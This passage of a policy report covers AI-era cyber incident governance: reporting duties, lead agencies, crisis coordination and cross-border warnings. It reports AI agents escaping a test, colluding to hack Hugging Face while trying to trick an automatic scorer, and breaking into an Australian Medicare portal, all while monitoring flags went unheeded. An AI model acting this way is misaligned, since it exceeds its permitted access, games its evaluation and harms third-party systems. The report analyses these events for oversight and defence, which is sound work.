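If the NSA's test showed that a new model could take over a common type of pump controller, the Treasury's clearinghouse might receive a report of the flaw and pass it to the manufacturer, and CISA could publish a warning. The order specifically mentions local utilities and rural hospitals, but it gives no task to the EPA, which deals with water utilities, or to the health department. Even if all these officials did their jobs well, there might be nobody checking that a utility had disconnected its controller, and none of them could order it to do so.

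The tasks also overlap. The clearinghouse must decide which flaws to fix first, and CISA already does this for federal agencies. A utility that gets two different lists has to work out which to follow. CISA's directives may be weaker than they sound, since Federal News Network also reported in September that an inspector general had found government cyber directives lacked effective enforcement.

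Involving several agencies makes sense because the NSA knows how foreign spies break into networks and the Treasury knows the banks. The weakness is that the order gives the National Cyber Director a mostly consultative role, even though Congress created that office in 2021 to coordinate this kind of work.

### What voluntary cooperation can do

When AI models found critical flaws in PHP, governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October to protect them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The new British and American reporting duties weren't in force, and no legislature could have acted in time. Advice works well when the danger is obvious, the remedy is cheap and temporary, and the organisation that acts gets most of the benefit.

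Another argument for cooperation is that a company that has just lost control of its network may speak more openly to the NCSC, which can't fine it, than to a regulator that can. If both get the same report within 24 hours, the company's lawyers may cut it to the minimum. The UK Bill reduces this risk by asking at first only for the organisation's name, the service affected and brief details.

Voluntary schemes can also become stricter without a new law. Sidley's *Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier* (2026) notes that if AI-enabled defence becomes a baseline expectation, companies' existing contracts may not account for it. A customer might then demand that a company use AI-enabled defence, or a court might ask why the company had not done so.

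The UK Cyber Resilience Pledge relies on reputation. Signatories promise investors, customers and suppliers that their boards will take responsibility for cybersecurity, and the government urges them to meet the basic standards of Cyber Essentials. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers wrote to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses encouraging them to sign. Signing is voluntary, although security minister Dan Jarvis said in a speech that basic cyber hygiene was "no longer optional".

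Letters to 180 companies are evidence of government effort, but they don't show that any company became safer. The pledge was also slow for a voluntary measure. It was meant to accompany a National Cyber Action Plan due in summer 2026, but at the start of December ministers were still promising the plan for later that month.

The choice of companies is a bigger problem. Large, well-known firms mostly have security staff, while the weakest security in a shared network is more likely to be at a small supplier that did not receive a letter. A pledge could still help if big signatories required their suppliers to get Cyber Essentials certification. techUK reports that certifications rose by almost 20% in the latest year, but only about 3% of British businesses said in a 2024 government survey that they had one.

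### What compulsion adds

A legal duty reaches organisations that would never volunteer, and it means each firm knows its competitors must spend money on security too. It is especially useful for reporting, because the victim has to do the work and others benefit from it. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in its latest year. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* cites a survey in which 43% of British businesses, or about 600,000 firms, had identified a breach or attack within a year. Most of these incidents were probably phishing emails that did little harm, but the NCSC can hardly know which attacks go unreported.

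Compulsory rules have had mixed results, though. A British review in 2022 found that just over half of essential operators had strengthened their policies and processes since the 2018 rules began, which is slow progress for organisations that run power and water supplies. The review also recorded complaints that operators couldn't tell which incidents they had to report, and the government now plans to set clearer thresholds after consulting them.

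Regulators also need staff to carry out checks. When the Commons committee debated the Bill in February, one critic said regulators lacked "the resources, the teeth and sometimes even the will" to enforce existing rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). The Bill lets regulators recover more of their costs from the companies they oversee, which should help with resources.

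Even large fines can come too late to change much. Clifford Chance (2025) describes two that the UK's data protection regulator imposed for poor security: £14 million on the outsourcing company Capita and £3.07 million on Advanced, a software supplier to the health service. Each came more than two and a half years after the cyberattack on the company. Other companies may take the warning seriously, but an inspector finding the same weaknesses before the attacks would have done far more good.

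On 3 December the UK government announced stronger legal requirements. Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure will no longer be allowed to pay ransoms, and medium and large companies will have to report ransomware attacks. The reporting requirement would cover firms like Jaguar Land Rover that the Bill leaves out. The ban addresses the harm that paying a ransom can do to others, because a council that pays may get its files back while financing an attack on somebody else.

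Britain's planned ban on ransomware payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure operators probably won't reduce attacks much if Britain acts alone. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites participants at a workshop in early 2025 who said that most attackers are opportunists, and that British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world total. Ransomware gangs received about $820 million in 2025. If 5% of that came from Britain, the ban would take at most $41 million from them, and less than that because most private companies would still be allowed to pay. A hospital without working backups would also lose the last resort of paying the ransom, so the ban needs to come with money for backups.

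Governments could reasonably require a few basic protections and incident reports, provide inspectors and grants for small operators, and leave the rest to cooperation.

### Slow laws and fast models

The British government announced its Bill in July 2024 and introduced it to Parliament in November 2025. MPs passed it in June 2026, and by the autumn it was in its final stages in the Lords. The incident-reporting duties will start only after further consultation and secondary legislation. Open-weight models catch up with restricted ones within months, so by the time the duties start, attackers might be able to use a freely downloadable model for attacks that required a restricted one when the Bill reached Parliament.

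In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The government responded on 12 October, saying it would consider strengthening the Bill and look at the reporting of near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment will also need secondary legislation.

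The clause is fairly narrow. Miller says it lets the government collect information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company caught one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from live systems. Because the company stopped the agent, the case did not count as an incident, and reporting it would be voluntary. Miller has an interest in wider rules because his company specialises in AI security, but aviation has long learned from near misses.

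Much of what these laws require doesn't depend on AI. A water company needs an inventory, separate networks and tested backups whichever model the attacker uses, and incident reports are just as useful even though CIRCIA predates ChatGPT. Slow lawmaking causes more trouble when a law contains details that go out of date, such as a list of dangerous techniques or a fixed number of days for patching. Legislators can put the lasting duties in the law and let regulators update the details. Both the British Bill and the TSA's rewritten order take this approach.

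The drawback is that companies can't tell from the Bill exactly which incidents will count as significant, and ministers could later add whole sectors with less scrutiny from Parliament than a new law would get. According to the law firm TLT, the Bill requires a report every five years on whether it is working. Attackers' tools change quickly, so a short yearly review of the technical requirements would be more useful.

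### A lead body, a common form and agreed triggers

A lead body with a limited role seems more practical than a single regulator for all critical infrastructure. The lead body would receive every report, keep one list of urgent flaws and settle disagreements between agencies, while specialist regulators continued to inspect and fine. A single regulator would end most disputes over who is in charge, but it would have to understand dialysis machines as well as power grids, and merging a dozen regulators would distract them from inspections for years.

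The Dutch system already does part of this. Organisations register on the NCSC's portal and report significant incidents to the NCSC, which informs the ministry responsible for the sector. In the United States, the National Cyber Director could settle disputes and CISA could receive the reports. But CISA would need more staff, because a lead body that can't read the reports it receives would be worse than several agencies that can.

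Shared reporting forms are the easiest reform, since agencies can adopt the same questions without merging. CISA's new voluntary form, published on 9 November, uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, so that analysts can see when two reports describe the same campaign. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single website through which companies could meet several EU reporting duties at once. But only a change in the law can reconcile deadlines that are counted from different moments.

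Agreed triggers would set out in advance who does what when a measurable event occurs. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for AI capabilities, with one agency leading on each kind of risk. For example, a government could decide that when an open-weight model first takes over a well-defended test network, utilities have 30 days to disconnect every controller that doesn't need to be online. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach roughly that level in 2027, so a utility could start budgeting for the work now.

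A trigger needs a test that outsiders can trust, but AISI's December result came from a network with a set-up mistake and no human defenders. If the threshold is too low, operators will stop responding after several expensive false alarms. If it is too high, criminals could have the model before the 30 days begin. Two levels could limit both errors, with the first requiring a cheap step such as checking the inventory and only the second requiring disconnection. Someone would also need the legal power to enforce disconnection, and no federal agency clearly has that power over American water utilities.

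## Responding to attacks that cross sectors and borders

When an intruder moves from one organisation's network into another's, each victim sees only part of the attack. Suppose someone breaks into a software firm in Ireland and uses its maintenance connections to reach a hospital in Leeds and a power company in Ohio. The firm knows which customers it connects to, the hospital knows which machines have stopped working, and the FBI may recognise the attacker, but none of them can give the others orders.

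A response usually goes through these steps in order, though some overlap.

| Step | Who has the information | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whoever holds the logs, which may be the victim, its supplier or the company the attack came from | Security staff at each organisation |
| Notice to those affected | The first organisation to find the break-in | That organisation, unless the law requires notice |
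| A shared account of events | Each victim has a piece, and police or spy agencies may know the attacker | Nobody by default; a national cyber agency can lead if the victims cooperate |
| Priorities | Operators know what will fail next | Each operator for its own systems; ministers for public money and emergency teams |
| Containment | The victim's engineers and network providers | The system's owner, though a connected firm can cut its own side |
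| Restoration | The owner's engineers and suppliers | The owner, but its partners decide when to reconnect |
| Review | Whoever kept the records | The same organisation, unless an investigator has legal powers |

In two break-ins in 2026, the intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was running. OpenAI did not intend either one, and it later released far more evidence than a criminal would, so outsiders can follow who knew what at each step.

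### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test.

OpenAI's August technical report describes several missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they shut the service down and fixed what they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, before incident managers had grasped that the agents were working together.

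| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Knew nothing | Knew its agents had taken over an internal service | Knew nothing |
| 16 July | Knew AI agents had broken in, but not whose they were | Knew what Hugging Face had announced | Knew what Hugging Face had announced |
| 20 July | Learned that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Found the link and told Hugging Face | Still didn't know who was responsible |
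| 21 July | Could discuss the cause publicly | Announced that its models were responsible | Learned that from OpenAI |
| 26 August | Had published its own reconstruction | Published its technical report | Read an independent account of the agents' behaviour |

Hugging Face found the intruder itself. It ended the attack two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Hugging Face also went to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

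The companies linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those logins, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. A national agency that held both companies' evidence might have made the link sooner. An earlier link would have mattered because Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

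Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial AI models, but they refused because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours instead of days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. AI companies could also approve incident responders in advance, though a small firm may not think of applying until it needs help.

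Early accounts of an attack are often wrong in places. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face later corrected details of how long the attack had lasted and who had set up an outside system that the agents used. A first notice should therefore identify which facts are still uncertain, so that other organisations can act on it without treating it as final.

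For the review, OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

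OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for answers to the test. The outside researchers found that the agents' most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. As a preventive measure, hiding the answers better would not remove that motive.

OpenAI also limited what the researchers could examine. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the investigation covered the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July but not OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the planned repairs. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

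The United States once had a standing body to review major cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It could not compel companies to hand over documents, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

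The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and notified the government on 10 September. Emails tabled in parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the break-in and another four to tell anyone in Australia.

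The notice then moved slowly through the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out what happened:

| September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10th, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11th, 2.12 pm | Staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15th | Staff confirm the flaw, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
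| 19th | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in |
| 24th | The prime minister announces it |

Taking the portal offline was a fairly easy decision because Services Australia rated the impact as low and few people needed the portal urgently, but the decision still came five days after the email. Officials worried that OpenAI might make the matter public before they were ready, and one planned to ask the company to agree to say nothing without the government's consent. Staying silent briefly can protect a system while engineers repair it, but other agencies with similar websites still need a private warning.

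### What a duty to notify would have changed

If Australian law had required notice within 24 hours of discovery, as NIS2 does for serious incidents, the government would have learned of the break-in by about 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. Such a law would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. A duty to notify therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor agents while they run.

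A duty to tell victims would have changed little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI contacted the company on the day OpenAI found the link. A duty to report near misses could have done more. If OpenAI had told a regulator on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, the regulator could have questioned the decision to resume testing two days later. But the regulator would have needed the power to delay the tests and staff who understood the report.

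Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and that it had since learned to give notice "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. A law requiring notice of every odd action by an agent could overwhelm small organisations, so the threshold should depend on whether the agent entered or changed someone else's system without permission.

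Notices also have to reach the right person. In September 2025 the Australian telephone company Optus emailed the government about failed emergency calls, but used an address that officials had retired. Muzaffar (2025) reports in *Australia’s telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails* that the messages went unread for more than a day. More than 600 calls had failed and three people died. Governments could avoid missing such notices by publishing one phone number that someone answers day and night, and ringing it occasionally to check.

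Organisations don't always obey a duty to notify. Services Australia took at least 50 days to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 data breaches, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare case, including compulsory incident reports and a new AI regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a reporting law (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties, so that they have a reason to report before their lawyers have settled every detail.

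### Breaches of US agencies in autumn 2026

On 30 November, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, the kind of AI hacking program the NCSC had also seen in Britain. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA gave no total and named no agency. CISA's statement confirms that attackers used AI against the US government, but it doesn't show which of the season's well-known breaches involved AI.

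| Breach | What officials have said | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in CISA's alert | Attackers targeted several levels of government and infrastructure | Yes, according to CISA |
| Banks and other financial firms in South Korea | Attackers stole data on about 67,000 people | Yes, according to the FBI, which names the framework ARTEX |
| An unclassified system in which US intelligence analysts, including the CIA's, study public information | The breach did not disrupt classified systems | Unnamed sources say investigators suspect ARTEX |
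| FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit | Intruders reached a "limited subset" of its systems | Unknown |

IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* distinguishes the reported use of ARTEX in the intelligence breach from what investigators have confirmed. That breach and the one at FinCEN both became public on 24 November, but it is unclear whether they are connected, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*.

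On 22 November, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told ABC that the bank and air-travel outages that month "were not coordinated" and were not the work of a foreign state. He attributed them to system upgrades. Freedom Bunker's *Treasury Hacked Hours After CIA* (2026), a hostile account, contrasts his remarks with the breaches announced two days later, but the breaches don't prove him wrong because he was talking about the outages.

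The breach at FinCEN shows how an attack on a government office can affect a whole sector. Banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, and the breach interrupted some of that work. FinCEN extended its deadlines and kept a telephone hotline open for urgent cases. The FBI, CISA and outside specialists are investigating.

The FBI's alert of 13 November said some attackers using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. An organisation that needs an hour to find the right manager loses much of that time. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to shut down a live system can still take an hour. CISA therefore advises organisations to name in advance the people who may order containment.

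Whether those people should disconnect a system at the first alert depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If disconnecting an office network costs £20,000 in lost work and prevents a break-in that would cost £2 million, it is worthwhile when more than one alert in a hundred is real. A hospital ward would need much stronger evidence, because disconnecting its systems could harm patients.

### Who coordinates a national response

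In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive calls for agencies to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group after a major attack. The FBI leads the investigation, CISA helps victims protect and restore their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. The government formed one in December 2020, after Russian spies had used a SolarWinds software update to enter federal networks. The group lets agencies compare information and plan together, but does not give them new powers.

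According to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, CISA is supposed to coordinate the civilian response but has no clear authority to direct other agencies. The paper proposes giving CISA more authority and setting up a physical operations centre. Officials from CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, and state and local government would work together there, partly because an attack might cut their normal communications.

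The centre would probably speed up decisions between agencies. It would do less to contain attacks, because private companies own most American infrastructure and usually don't have to follow the government's advice. Power and telephone companies should also have seats at the centre, since they can disconnect equipment and know what will fail if they do.

In Britain, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee. One department leads the response, such as the health department after an attack on hospitals, and the National Cyber Security Centre provides technical advice. Having a lead department makes political responsibility fairly clear, but an attack on a shared IT supplier may affect several departments at once.

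In the EU, national response teams exchange technical details, senior crisis officials from member states meet through a body called EU-CyCLONe, and governments make political decisions in the Council of the EU. National authorities still issue the orders, so a hospital in Lyon takes instructions from the French government rather than the EU. The EU has also created a reserve of private security firms that can help a country whose own experts are overwhelmed.

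### What exercises have found

In the first Cyber Storm, a large US exercise in 2006, participants struggled to see that problems in different sectors belonged to one attack, a weakness that still matters. According to the Department of Homeland Security's report, they generally dealt well with single attacks but treated most incidents as separate events.

In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a response plan but had not tested it locally, so it wasn't immediately clear who should lead. Some staff had to use personal phones and WhatsApp because email was down. This supports CSIS's case for a shared room, although a printed list of names and phone numbers would also have helped and cost almost nothing.

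CISA ran its first exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. After a second exercise, it published a playbook in January 2025 on the information companies could share with it about such incidents. Sharing is voluntary, so the playbook works only if a company recognises an incident and chooses to report it.

The lessons of an exercise are also easy to ignore. Cygnus, a British exercise on pandemic flu in 2016, found that the country's plans were inadequate for a severe outbreak. The government had completed fewer than half of the recommended improvements by the time Covid-19 arrived. Publishing each recommendation with a deadline and a responsible official would make such delays harder to hide, although some details of cyber defences would have to stay secret.

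### Agreeing on actions in advance

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public register of responses to possible AI crises. A public authority would write a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a response stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then check the responses for gaps and conflicts.

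A cloud company might plan to disconnect any customer with an infected network, while a hospital plans to move its patient records to that company during an attack. Each plan makes sense by itself, but unless someone compares them first, the hospital might discover the conflict only in an emergency.

Organisations can also be more willing to act when they know what others will do. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed much less when they didn't know how much was needed to avoid disaster. He infers that AI companies face a similar problem when they can't see how others would respond. The argument fits the earlier example of connected firms that protect themselves only if their partners do, although the experiments didn't involve companies under attack.

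Companies may resist making fixed commitments because these limit their freedom. They could also easily file a vague plan. To discourage that, Mengesha suggests giving companies with good plans advantages such as easier access to government contracts, or requiring companies to deposit money that they lose if they fail to act. He would let only the relevant organisations see the detailed plans, because attackers could use them to learn how to provoke a shutdown.

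Plans also tend to be designed for the last attack. Britain's official inquiry into Covid-19 concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on flu. A cyber plan written in late 2026 might rely on staff noticing bursts of automated activity, which reveal today's AI frameworks but may not reveal next year's.

Planners have good reason to avoid detailed scripts, but they can still make many useful commitments that don't depend on the attacker's methods. A hospital can decide in advance who may disconnect a network at night, which services must continue and whom to call, without knowing how an intruder will get in. Exercises can then test those decisions against an unfamiliar attack while the usual manager is away.

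### Warning other countries

Allies often share technical warnings and issue joint advice, as the Five Eyes agencies did in June. An unexplained break-in is more dangerous between rivals. If the OpenAI agent had entered a Chinese government health website instead of an Australian one, officials in Beijing might have mistaken it for American spying during the 12 weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

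On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. The two governments also agreed to a wider dialogue on AI. Such a channel could let one side quickly explain that an agent had escaped from a test and that its developer had stopped it.

But a channel between governments helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical officials may work better than one between ministers, because answering it has less political meaning. The two countries could also test it regularly, so that a call would not itself seem alarming.

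Nuclear safety provides a useful precedent. In 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Later that year, countries agreed a convention that requires a government to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The notice includes the time and place of the accident and the likely spread of radiation, so a government can warn its neighbours without revealing secret reactor designs.

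Rival governments could similarly tell each other when an agent escaped, which of the other country's systems it reached, whether it is still running and whom to contact. They shouldn't have to share the model or describe its abilities in detail. Software flaws are harder to disclose, because the victim needs to know how to protect itself, but the same flaw may exist in thousands of systems elsewhere. The sender could tell the victim to disconnect the affected system immediately and give the technical details to the software's maker, which could prepare a patch for everyone.

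A government might also call a deliberate attack an accident. The affected country could check part of this claim by asking for the times and network addresses the agent had used and comparing them with its own logs, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence. A match would show that the other government knew about the break-in, but not that it was unintended. Prompt notice and proof that the agent had stopped would make an accident easier to believe.
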